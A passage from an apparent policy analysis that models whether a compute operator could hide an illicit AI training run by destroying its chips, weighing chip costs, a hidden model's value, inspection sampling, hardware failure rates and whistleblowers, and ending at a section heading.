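When chips are scarce, an operator that destroys them loses more than their resale price, because it also loses the income they would have earned until replacements arrived. SemiAnalysis found in the spring of 2026 that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to come online until August or September. If an operator lost $2.35 per chip-hour while waiting five months for new H100s, the delay would cost it about $8,500 a chip. That would add $270 million to the base-case loss, before deducting savings on electricity and other running costs.

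An operator that could not replace its chips would lose all their remaining use. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reports that a provider in eastern China was asking 84,000 yuan a month for an eight-chip H100 server on a five-year lease, or about 5 million yuan over the full term. A seller was asking 3.4 million yuan for such a server in September. The lease had not yet closed, and the rent would also have to cover the provider's power, space and staff. An operator that can buy a replacement immediately loses at most the purchase price, so remaining use sets the value only when supply is short.

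Export controls have produced the highest prices. Freedom Bunker puts a B300 server on the Chinese grey market at about 22 million yuan ($3 million, or $375,000 a chip), up from 15 million yuan a few months earlier. If a B300 delivered twice as many FLOP a second as an H100 (an assumption for illustration), the base-case run would need about 16,000 of them, and destroying them would cost $6 billion, three times the gain. But smuggled chips would be unlikely to appear in a verifier's registry, and an operator so short of computing power might also value the hidden run more.

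Elsewhere, the same controls have pushed prices down. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a dealer saw B300 sales surge after the US rule of November 2026. The Business Times describes Asian data centers trying to pass spare capacity to American customers as the B300's rent fell 7 percent from its end-of-October level. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden excess of supply. According to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays The Information's reporting, an executive at one AI service provider said that multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks. Sellers were also offering discounts and faster delivery.

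A verifier cannot rely on the value of the chips to deter an operator from destroying them, because that value can fall quickly. A 40 percent fall in the value of a $25,000 chip would reduce the cost of destroying the base-case chips to about $480 million, and the operator could wait for such a fall before destroying anything. According to Exit Technologies, GPU resale values stay stable for long periods and then drop suddenly, as they did after Nvidia announced Blackwell.

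If an insurer paid half the value of the destroyed chips, the base-case operator would lose only $400 million. But property insurance does not normally cover deliberate damage, so the operator would have to present the loss as an accident to an insurer with its own reasons to investigate. Debt also discourages destruction when the chips are collateral. Asianet Newsable reports that Nebius borrowed about $775 million against its installed GPUs and customer contracts. A lender with this kind of collateral would want to know what had happened to 32,000 chips, and might demand early repayment.

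### Chips near retirement

Age reduces the cost of destroying a chip more predictably than market conditions do. Companies write down the value of their hardware on a fixed schedule. Bizety's *GPU Depreciation* reports that the cloud provider CoreWeave spreads the cost of a GPU evenly over six years, while Nebius uses four. CloudRift also assumes a four-year life but expects an H100 system to keep 20 percent of its value at the end. The table applies the three schedules to a chip that cost $31,000.

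| Age | Six years, nothing left | Four years, nothing left | Four years, 20 percent left |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $31,000 | $31,000 | $31,000 |
| 2 years | $20,700 | $15,500 | $18,600 |
| 4 years | $10,300 | $0 | $6,200 |
| 6 years | $0 | $0 | $6,200 |

Destroying 32,000 four-year-old chips would cost about $330 million on the six-year schedule, about $200 million with 20 percent of the value left, and nothing on the remaining schedule. The actual loss, even for chips with an accounting value of zero, is what they would have sold for or earned, and in 2026 that was well above the value on most schedules. The H100 went on the market in March 2023, and used ones are still listed at $25,000 or more. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found rents for every GPU it tracked to be 9 to 143 percent higher than six-year straight-line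 depreciation would imply. Even the H100's six-year-old predecessor, the A100, cost more to rent than it had in January.

A100 prices also show how low a chip's value can go. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes a retired cluster with 9,600 A100s and estimates that the chips were worth about $24 million, or $2,500 each. The seller asked $59.7 million for the whole system, or about $6,200 per chip. Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay* notes that the listing ended without a confirmed sale. Laurent gives a price of $7,800 for a refurbished A100 from a specialized dealer.

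Older chips are slower, so an operator needs more of them. According to Latent Space, sellers presented the H100 as three times as powerful as the A100. At that ratio, the base-case run would take about 96,000 A100s, nearly the whole fleet. At $2,500 each, destroying them would cost $240 million, less than a third of the base-case figure. At the dealer's price it would cost $750 million, but an operator would be unlikely to sell 96,000 old chips for that much.

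If the chances of detection stay the same, an A100 price of $2,500 also lowers the penalty at which the operator switches to destroying its chips, from $1.07 billion to about $320 million. At a $3 billion penalty, the operator would expect to make $1.16 billion from the run, compared with $600 million in the base case.

Losing chips that are about to be scrapped deters an operator almost not at all. The only remaining deterrents are the expected penalty and any charge for missing chips, which a rule-maker could set high enough to make up for the low resale value. Many chips are likely to reach this stage at once, since operators tend to replace hardware in bulk when a new generation arrives. But if an operator does the run on new chips and waits several years until it can destroy them cheaply, inspectors have all that time to find a record of it. The operator's cheapest option is to finish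 the run shortly before the chips are due to leave service.

### Falling prices per FLOP

The cost of destruction can also be written as

nv = (H ÷ T) × (v ÷ a)

where v ÷ a is the price of one FLOP a second of computing speed. For a run of a given size and length, the cost of destruction therefore falls at the same rate as that price. Latent Space gives an example from the last change of generation: the H100 was three times as powerful as the A100 for twice the price. Each unit of speed became a third cheaper, and so did destroying the chips behind a run of any given size.

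Current prices show a smaller drop. Suppose again that a Blackwell chip is twice as fast as an H100. Destroying the hardware behind the base-case run would cost about $1.15 billion with H100s in new servers, and about $900 million with B200s in new servers at $56,000 per chip. With B300s at the listed American prices, it would cost between $1.5 billion and $2.4 billion, because buyers were paying a large premium for the newest chip. Scarcity can therefore raise the cost by more than a new generation of chips lowers it, at least for a time.

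If the price of chips per unit of speed fell by 30 percent a year, an illustrative rate, the $800 million loss in the base case would shrink to about $135 million after five years. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the loss would fall from $80 million to about $13 million. Shavit also expects algorithms to become more efficient, so that training a model of a given capability takes fewer FLOP. An operator would then need fewer chips for the same model, and the cost of destroying them would fall even faster.

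The largest runs are an exception, because they have been growing more than fourfold a year. At that rate, even if prices fell 30 percent a year, destroying the chips behind a record-sized run would cost almost three times as much each year as the year before. The hardware loss therefore weakens fastest as a deterrent under rules with a fixed FLOP limit, because the hardware needed for a run just above the limit gets cheaper every year.

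## What a hidden run is worth

The gain from a hidden run, B, is harder to estimate than the cost of destroying the chips. For a commercial operator, plausible values range from about $300 million to $5 billion. The middle estimate is about $1 billion, which is half the base-case figure. The estimate depends mainly on how long the hidden model would stay ahead of anything the operator could have built lawfully.

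### The gain over the best lawful alternative

B is how much more the hidden run is worth, after costs, than the operator's best lawful alternative, which depends on the rule. If the rule only requires a report, the operator can train the same model openly, so B is just the value of secrecy. If the rule requires approval, the operator can wait for it. If it caps size, the operator can train a smaller model.

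Suppose a new model would earn $500 million a month for a year before newer models replaced it, for a total of $6 billion. If approval took four months and newer models still replaced it on the same date, the developer would earn $4 billion by waiting, so B would be $2 billion. If a smaller model that needed no approval could earn 80 percent as much from the start, the best lawful alternative would be worth $4.8 billion, and B would fall to $1.2 billion.

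Developers sometimes delay training. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, put off training a powerful new model over security concerns. A delay costs a developer less if its competitors are held up too, as they would be under an approval process that delayed every developer equally. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a statement that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

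A model trained with less computing can also score nearly as high as a larger one. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, scores 149.7. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its estimate for the DeepSeek model is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just under the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The GPT-5 estimate is speculative, but it suggests that a developer could reach about the same score eight months later with a seventh of the computing. By then, the best model scored more than 11 points higher.

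A larger run also doesn't guarantee a better model. Epoch's equally speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times the figure for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 came out a month earlier and scores three points lower. An operator deciding whether to break the rule has to allow for the chance that the hidden run produces an unremarkable model.

### What developers pay for comparable runs

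One way to estimate the gain is from what developers spend on similar runs, since a developer would not knowingly spend more on a run than it expected to get back. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Their main method counts energy and the hardware's depreciation during the run, then adds staff costs to get the full cost of development. Epoch AI puts hardware at 47 to 67 percent of that total and staff at 29 to 49 percent. In 2024 it projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

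More recent data show somewhat slower growth. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, tracks Epoch's estimates to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That is about a doubling each year, which may be too low because Epoch has no estimate of training compute for most leading models released in 2026.

By comparison, the base-case run would use about $139 million of rented chip time. But the final run is a small part of what a model costs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including about $500 million on the final runs behind released models. If the final run were also 10 percent of the total in the base case, the computing behind the hidden model would cost about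 $1.4 billion. This method gives a range of $0.14 billion to $1.4 billion.

The cost of a run can differ from the gain. What a developer spends is a minimum for the total value it expected, but B excludes any value the operator could have had lawfully. If the operator would have employed the same researchers and run the same experiments anyway, that spending shouldn't count toward the gain. But a successful model can earn many times what it cost.

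The $1.4 billion may also be too high for an operator that follows the leading developers. Epoch AI argues that a competitor who learns from them what works could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. If so, such a company should spend a larger share of its computing on final runs. Epoch checked this against two Chinese developers, but the result was inconclusive because MiniMax fits the pattern and Z.ai does not.

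### Profit from a temporary lead

A more direct estimate starts from the extra income that a stronger model earns while it is ahead:

extra profit = R × g × t × k

where R is annual revenue, g is the proportion by which the model raises it, t is the length of the lead in years, and k is the part of each extra dollar left after the costs of earning it.

AI models now hold the lead only briefly. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year, but no later model has held first place for much more than three months. The Decoder reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with the median model staying on top for about seven weeks. A company may stay ahead for longer than that, because its new model sometimes replaces its own previous one. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, for example, OpenAI's o1 follows o1-mini, and o3-pro follows o3.

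A model that is no longer the best can still be better than anything customers can get for free. Epoch AI calculated that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. This uses a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score strictly higher, the lag is six months. Epoch says both figures may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and developers don't always release their best closed models. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*. In a separate comparison, Epoch found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

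Annual revenue of $50 billion is a realistic figure for R. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI was earning at about that rate at the end of November, unchanged in two months. Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026) says an earlier figure of about $70 billion had come down to $50 billion, partly because of different accounting. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* both rely on an unnamed person for the third-quarter figure of $10 billion. None of these figures comes from published, audited accounts.

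Anthropic's figures come from a securities filing. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*) and $33.2 billion in the nine months to September (Observer, 2026, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*). Third-quarter revenue was therefore about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. These part-year figures are probably unaudited too, unlike the $4.6 billion for 2025, because auditors normally sign off only the full-year accounts in a prospectus. The two companies have also calculated revenue differently, so their totals are not strictly comparable.

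Suppose a hidden model raises a company's annual revenue of $50 billion by 10 percent. The extra $5 billion a year comes to $0.67 billion if the lead lasts seven weeks, or $1.67 billion if it lasts four months, before costs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) calculates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. The table applies these two proportions to leads of different lengths.

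| Length of lead | Extra revenue | Left after serving costs | Left after partner fees and marketing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | $0.67 billion | $0.57 billion | $0.44 billion |
| 4 months | $1.67 billion | $1.42 billion | $1.10 billion |
| 8 months | $3.33 billion | $2.83 billion | $2.20 billion |
| 12 months | $5.00 billion | $4.25 billion | $3.30 billion |

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss as $10.9 billion and Anthropic's as $567 million. Those losses include research and training costs, which do not grow with each new customer, so the share of an extra sale that a company keeps is a better guide to what more revenue is worth to it. OpenAI may keep a smaller share than Anthropic does.

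The 10 percent is the least certain number in the calculation. Revenue does seem to depend on how good a company's models are compared with its rivals'. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140 percent to about 47 percent in the third quarter, while OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half, and thezvi attributes Anthropic's slowdown partly to a period when its models compared less well. But The Straits Times notes that OpenAI had also cut its prices aggressively and put more effort into AI agents, so the effect of the models alone is unknown and could be well above or below 10 percent.

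The extra income might also outlast the lead. The investment-data firm PitchBook argues in *Anthropic* (2026) that leads on benchmarks fade but the cost to customers of switching suppliers does not. If customers won during a seven-week lead stayed for a year, the gain would be close to the bottom row of the table. But customers with a cheap substitute are harder to keep, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

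Another reason to expect a longer lead is that all the evidence on its length comes from a market in which every developer can train as large a model as it can afford. Under an effective cap, law-abiding competitors could catch up only through better methods. The eight months between GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro give a rough idea of how long that might take. An eight-month lead would be worth about $2.2 billion after costs, so other developers' compliance makes breaking the cap more profitable.

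The operator must also subtract what its chips would otherwise have earned. Anthropic says customer demand exceeds its computing supply, and in the first half of 2026 it took in nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers. At that ratio, $139 million of chip time could have brought in about $950 million in sales. The last hours of chip time are probably worth less than the average, and most lawful uses of the chips also involve some training. Still, when chips are scarce, the computing for a hidden run can cost the operator far more than its rental price.

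### How secrecy lowers the gain

To earn money from the model, the operator has to let customers use it. If the model is visibly better than the operator's declared training runs could explain, the verifier and competitors have reason to ask where it came from. The operator can reduce that risk by holding the model back, selling a weakened version or limiting access to a few customers, but each option lowers revenue.

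Delay reduces what a hidden model can earn because competitors keep improving. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.2 points a month. At that rate, competitors would catch up with a hidden model that was five points ahead about four months after its training finished. Suppose an open seller would make $1.1 billion after costs from a four-month lead. An operator that waited two months and then sold a version that brought in only half the extra revenue would make about $275 million, a quarter as much.

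An operator that keeps the run secret can still make some commercial gain from the model. A high score is weak evidence of a model's training compute, since Grok 4 scored lower than GPT-5 despite a much larger estimated run, so the operator could credit the model's success to better methods. Restricted sales are also normal. Anthropic, for instance, makes its Mythos 5.2 model available only to vetted organizations.

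An operator that keeps the model for its own research avoids most of these limits. No customer sees the model, and rumors of it might not seem odd, since leading developers already hold back some of their best systems. The hidden model can help develop the next lawful model by writing code, planning experiments and analyzing results. The operator can then sell the lawful model openly, with a training record that complies with the rule.

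### The value of faster research

One way to value internal use is by the research spending it saves. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $1 billion a month. If a hidden model made that spending 10 percent more productive for four months, the gain would be about $400 million, and at 50 percent it would be about $2 billion. Only the improvement over the operator's best lawful model counts, since the operator could use the lawful model anyway.

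This method values a gain in research productivity as highly as an equal increase in research spending, which may be too generous. Four months of research at one and a half times the usual speed puts a developer two months ahead. If the developer then releases a better lawful model two months early, and that model raises revenue by 10 percent, the $50 billion company earns about $550 million after costs instead of $2 billion. The $550 million estimate would be too low if each model sped up work on the next and the head start grew.

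The 2026 evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research is mixed. According to thezvi, Anthropic's business plan centers on AI systems that improve their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. PitchBook reports that Anthropic merges more than 80 percent of its production code through Claude, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code a day as they did from 2021 to 2024. These figures show a large change in how the company works, but code volume is a poor measure of research progress, and Anthropic has an incentive to promote such figures because it is about to sell shares.

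Capability scores can support arguments both for and against the view that AI is already speeding up AI research. Epoch AI found that frontier models improved almost twice as fast after April 2024, gaining about 15 points a year on its index, up from about 8. Data from the research organization METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, show a similar acceleration of 40 percent in October 2024. But both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which explain them at least as well as AI-driven research does. Progress on Epoch's index has been linear since September 2024. If AI had greatly accelerated research during 2026, scores should have started to rise faster, unless each new point had become harder to gain or the best systems were still unreleased.

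On this evidence, a 50 percent increase in research productivity from one hidden model is a high assumption, and 10 percent is easier to defend. Internal use still matters for enforcement, because the operator can benefit without selling anything that might draw attention to the run.

### A low, middle and high estimate

The illustrative estimates below all assume that the $50 billion company increases its revenue by 10 percent and keeps 66 percent of the increase. Each estimate is net of $139 million for the run's computing.

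| Estimate | Assumptions | Gain (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Seven-week lead, no benefit to research | $0.3 billion |
| Middle | Four-month lead, no benefit to research | $1 billion |
| High | Extra revenue lasts a year, and research is 50 percent more productive for four months | $5 billion |

The true gain could fall below the low estimate if the run failed, secrecy reduced sales, or a smaller lawful model did nearly as well. It could exceed the high estimate for a larger company or for a government that valued the model for strategic reasons.

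The base case of $2 billion lies between the middle and high estimates. It is about what the company would earn from an eight-month lead, which is plausible if a cap is holding its competitors back. In today's market, $2 billion would be high for a commercial operator.

Under the base-case penalties, destroying the chips has an expected cost of $1.4 billion. At the middle estimate of the run's value, B, an operator would lose about $400 million by doing the run and destroying the chips, so it would comply. At the high estimate, it would make $3.6 billion. The verifier can't observe B, and an operator will act on its own forecast, which may be too optimistic. Penalties based on the middle estimate would therefore fail to deter the operators that expect the most from a hidden run.

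## How likely destruction is to fail as concealment

In the base case, the verifier has a 20 percent chance of proving the run after the operator has destroyed the chips. If this probability, r, rose to 40 percent, the $3 billion penalty would deter the run. Nobody can measure r, because no scheme of this kind has operated, but a range of 10 to 50 percent is defensible for a company. The verifier might find a chip that the operator missed, or have read one before the operator destroyed it. Staff, power meters and accounts can also provide evidence.

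### How many chips the verifier inspects

Shavit calculates the number of inspections with a formula, Equation 1 of the paper:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

The verifier inspects s chips in every monitoring period of Tₘ days and wants to catch a violation with probability p. The training run uses H FLOP over T days, and a is the number of FLOP one chip performs in a day. The run therefore needs at least H ÷ (aT) chips, which is a fraction H ÷ (aTC) of a fleet of C chips.

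A chip used in the run provides evidence only if it has logged a snapshot. If a chip logs an average of f snapshots a day, the chance that it logs at least one in a monitoring period is 1 − e^(−f × Tₘ). Multiplying this by the share of chips used in the run gives the chance that a single random draw finds evidence. The ratio of logarithms is the number of draws needed to reduce the chance that every draw misses to 1 − p. The last factor, Tₘ ÷ T, divides those draws among the run's monitoring periods.

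Shavit's table lists 60 inspections a year for a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a fleet of 100,000 chips. This figure is based on a 30-day monitoring period, one snapshot every ten days and a 90 percent chance of detection. It is also based on the assumptions that the chips run at peak speed and that the operator can divide the work among them perfectly. If the rule limits the size of a run, H includes only the computing done after the run passes the limit.

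The figure of 60 inspections a year is somewhat cautious. The equation gives about 45 for a 30-day run on 49,000 chips and 59 for a year-long run on 4,000 chips. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 60 inspections would take one person about three weeks.

### Destroying only some of the chips

The table shows how likely the verifier is to find at least one surviving chip from the base-case run if it inspects 60 chips afterward, drawing again whenever the operator cannot present the chip it picked. The table counts every surviving chip as holding a record, which nearly all would.

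| Used chips destroyed | Used chips left | Whole fleet left | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16,000 | 84,000 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 3,200 | 71,200 | 94% |
| 95% | 1,600 | 69,600 | 75% |
| 99% | 320 | 68,320 | 25% |
| 99.6% | 120 | 68,120 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 32 | 68,032 | 3% |

An operator that destroyed nine-tenths of the chips, at a cost of $720 million, would gain almost no protection. To get the chance of detection below 10 percent, it can leave only about 120 of the 32,000 chips intact. Sparing those 120 would save it $3 million, so it has little reason not to destroy them too. If there were only ten inspections, the operator could leave about 720 chips, but it would still have to destroy almost 98 percent of the total.

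Sampling on this modest scale therefore forces the operator into near-total destruction, which the verifier can hardly overlook.

### How many chips fail in ordinary use

The base-case operator has to explain the loss of 32 percent of its fleet. Chips fail in ordinary use, but many published statistics count interruptions to training jobs, which are far more common than dead chips. The chips in a large run are synchronized, so a fault in one can stop thousands of others.

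*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta trained Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. According to DatacenterDynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*, only three needed significant manual intervention, and automation handled the rest. The faulty chips may not have survived, though, since automated systems can also handle an interruption by switching to a spare server.

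More recent data from Meta cover a job on about 32,000 GPUs, almost exactly the size of the base case. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day at that size. It attributes 78 percent of interruptions to hardware, but that includes network equipment and storage, and only about a third of the 678 interruptions it lists clearly involved the GPU or its own memory.

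Many of these faults do no lasting damage. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting training on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, and that a separate study of 256 GPUs put the share at 73 percent. These figures are too far apart to show how many interruptions ruin a chip.

Direct counts of failed hardware are scarcer and mostly come from older machines. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) followed 128 second-hand V100 GPUs for a year and recorded 58 incidents, only one of which required replacing a GPU. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyzes 19,319 GPUs from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for nearly seven years. About 22 percent of them had at least one recorded failure in that time.

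Titan also went through an unusually bad period, when it lost as many as 12 of its 18,688 nodes a day (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*). Each node had one GPU.

| Fleet | What the figure counts | Rate per GPU, a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 H100s | All unexpected interruptions | 17% | *From Detection to Recovery* |
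| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | All interruptions | 10% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions clearly involving the GPU | 3% | Salpekar and colleagues |
| 128 used V100s | GPUs that needed replacing | 0.8% | *DumpsterCluster* |
| Titan at its worst | Nodes lost | 23% | Zimmer and colleagues |

The annual rates are calculated from the published counts, assuming eight GPUs per server for Meta's newer job. Even Titan's worst rate, sustained for a whole year, would be lower than the base-case loss.

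An operator could still quote failure statistics selectively to explain 32,000 missing chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 failures a year. Those failures would explain the loss only if nearly every one had ruined a different chip and none of the ruined chips still existed for an inspector to examine. A broken chip remains on the premises or goes back to the supplier, and its record may still be readable.

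Independent chip failures can't explain the loss of 32,000 chips either. If each chip had a 5 percent chance of failing per year, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 1,230 in 90 days, and the total would rarely differ from that by more than 100. A loss of 32,000 requires a common cause, such as a fire, a flood or a manufacturing defect, and investigators can look for traces of it.

The Titan supercomputer shows what a genuine mass failure of chips looks like. By July 2017 the laboratory that ran it had replaced 9,500 GPUs, about half the machine's total. The laboratory, Nvidia and Titan's builder, Cray, had together traced the problem to a manufacturing fault on the card that carried the chip. Hotter and older units failed first, and at the peak Nvidia's model predicted which ones would fail with more than 90 percent accuracy. The failures built up over almost two years, and the laboratory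 replaced many of the units before they had failed.

Ordinary failures leave records as well. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes maintenance tickets from a ByteDance cluster that record the affected GPU, the type of fault and the time. Some faults also show up in temperature and power readings hours beforehand. Failures under warranty should also lead to claims. Nvidia's claims rose from 0.17 to 0.90 percent of product sales during 2025, according to Warranty Week (2026). An operator that reported 32,000 failures without tickets, warning signs or warranty claims would raise suspicion.

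Faults during the run may even make concealment harder. At the interruption rate of Meta's newer job, the base-case run would stop about 830 times in 90 days, and about 260 of those stops would involve a GPU or its memory. Any of those chips returned to the supplier by the end of the run could hold a record that the operator can no longer destroy.

### Smaller runs and older fleets

Chips destroyed to hide a smaller run are easier to pass off as losses from ordinary wear. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days uses 3,200 chips, or 3.2 percent of the base-case fleet. That is still more than most fleets would lose in three months, but a catastrophe is no longer needed to explain the loss. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period uses only 320 chips, fewer than a fleet of 100,000 would lose in 90 days at a failure rate of 2 percent a year.

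Smaller runs also require more inspections. Shavit's table gives 771 a year for a run of just under 10²⁵ FLOP in the same fleet, nearly 13 times as many as for the larger run. With only 60 inspections, the verifier would find at least one of 3,200 intact chips about 86 percent of the time, and at least one of 320 about 17 percent of the time. Missing chips also give the verifier less warning if the rule covers runs this small.

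Several operators could also share a run. If eight operators with 100,000 chips each contributed 4,000, each would lose only 4 percent of its fleet by destroying them. Shavit proposes treating the operators as one large operator and sampling from their combined stock. If the chips used in the run were still intact, sixty draws from the 800,000 would include at least one of them about 91 percent of the time. Sharing the run would also require eight organizations to keep the secret.

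The verifier has to expect more real failures in an older fleet, but estimates of how many differ widely. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, derives a rate of 0.3 failures per GPU per year from the Titan data. That rate includes the defective cards, and it is hard to reconcile with *SSH-Net*, in which 78 percent of the GPUs had no recorded failure. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* finds that over 95 percent of the GPUs in the best-cooled part of Titan survived three years.

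After the replacements, Titan's older GPUs were still failing at about 20 percent a year, against 4 percent for the new ones. A fleet of 100,000 chips failing at the older GPUs' rate would lose about 4,900 in 90 days, which is more than the 3,200 used in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. But older chips are also slower. At a third of the speed, as with the A100, the run would need 9,600 chips, twice the expected losses. No plausible failure rate could account for the 96,000 chips that a base-case run would need.

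### Inspections during the run

Destroying a chip does not undo an inspection that has already happened. Shavit's table assumes inspections every 30 days, so 60 draws a year means five per round. A 90-day run would still be in progress during the first two rounds. If the rule requires approval in advance, any record of the unapproved run proves a violation, and inspectors would find one about 98 percent of the time with ten draws over the two rounds. If the rule caps the size of a run, and the run passes the cap halfway through, only the second of these rounds could reveal the violation, and inspectors would find an incriminating record in its five draws about 76 percent of the time.

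For destruction to work, the operator has to finish the run and dispose of the chips between two inspections. This limits the length of the run, and a shorter run needs more chips. If the operator keeps the chips, the length of the run has little effect on the chance of detection. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to as much as 100 times its original length, on correspondingly fewer chips, lowers that chance by less than 5 percent, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection.

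In the base case, a run needs 48,000 chips to finish in 60 days, and destroying them costs $1.2 billion. To finish in 30 days, it needs 96,000 chips, which cost $2.4 billion to destroy. The run is worth only $2 billion, so destroying the chips would lose money even if the verifier never proved anything. With the base-case penalty and r at 0.2, inspections about every seven weeks would be enough to make destruction unprofitable.

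This result depends on how fast the chips run. If they ran at peak speed, as Shavit assumes, the operator would need 60 percent fewer of them, and the verifier would have to visit about every three weeks. A larger gain or cheaper chips would shorten the interval further. At one snapshot every ten days, only half the chips would have logged anything within a week, so very short intervals would require more frequent snapshots or larger samples.

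An operator that knows the inspection dates can start a run the day after an inspection, so the same number of inspections deters more if the verifier spreads them unpredictably over the year. Shavit similarly proposes catching runs before they finish by using rolling inspections and lowering the threshold for what counts as a large run.

The base-case value of r assumes that no inspector read any of the chips during the run. That is realistic if inspectors visit once a year, but not if they visit monthly. With monthly visits, they would probably have discovered the run before the operator destroyed anything.

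### People who know about the run

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence as ways to learn about a violation from people. It considers whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use because they need no new technology, but calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the number of accomplices and their continued loyalty. Interviews are similarly uncertain, since they work only if some accomplices fail to lie convincingly.

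The number of people matters because any one of them can end the secret. If k people know enough to expose the run and each reports it with probability x, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − x)^k

If 50 people each have a 1 percent chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. With 200 people it is 87 percent. If each person's chance is only 0.1 percent, the figures are 5 and 18 percent. These inputs are illustrative, and the formula assumes that people decide independently. Colleagues who share loyalties or a fear of their employer will tend to stay silent together, which makes a large group safer for the operator than the formula implies.

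Destroying the chips adds witnesses. A technician who maintains servers during a hidden run may notice nothing unusual, because training looks much like any other heavy workload. Getting rid of 32,000 chips, about 4,000 servers' worth, is plainly unusual. It also involves staff who had no part in the run, and some of them may have to support a false account of the loss to investigators, insurers and lenders.

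A reward for informants makes the secret more expensive to keep. If an informant received 10 percent of a $3 billion penalty, or $300 million, matching that sum for 50 people would cost the operator $15 billion, more than seven times the gain. In practice the operator could pay much less, since an informant collects only if the verifier proves the case. But if only the first person to report gets the reward, everyone involved has a reason to report before the others do.

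The people with the best evidence of a secret training run probably took part in it, so a reward is of little use to them if reporting the run could get them punished. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting the most dangerous AI development, has proposed a treaty that would give researchers who report secret training both incentives and safe harbor (protection from penalties). MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) discusses the treaty.

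MIRI argues that an operator could never be sure that everyone would stay silent. Its example is a network of tens of thousands of small sites, with technicians visiting each one. A run inside a few large data centers needs fewer people, so the argument applies less strongly to the base case.

Whistleblowers also need protection from their employers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites reporting that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers. It favors narrow, non-public channels, which would let an employee report a forbidden run without disclosing other trade secrets. A verifier that offered large rewards but no confidentiality might hear mostly from people who had already left the company.

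### Power, usage reports and accounts

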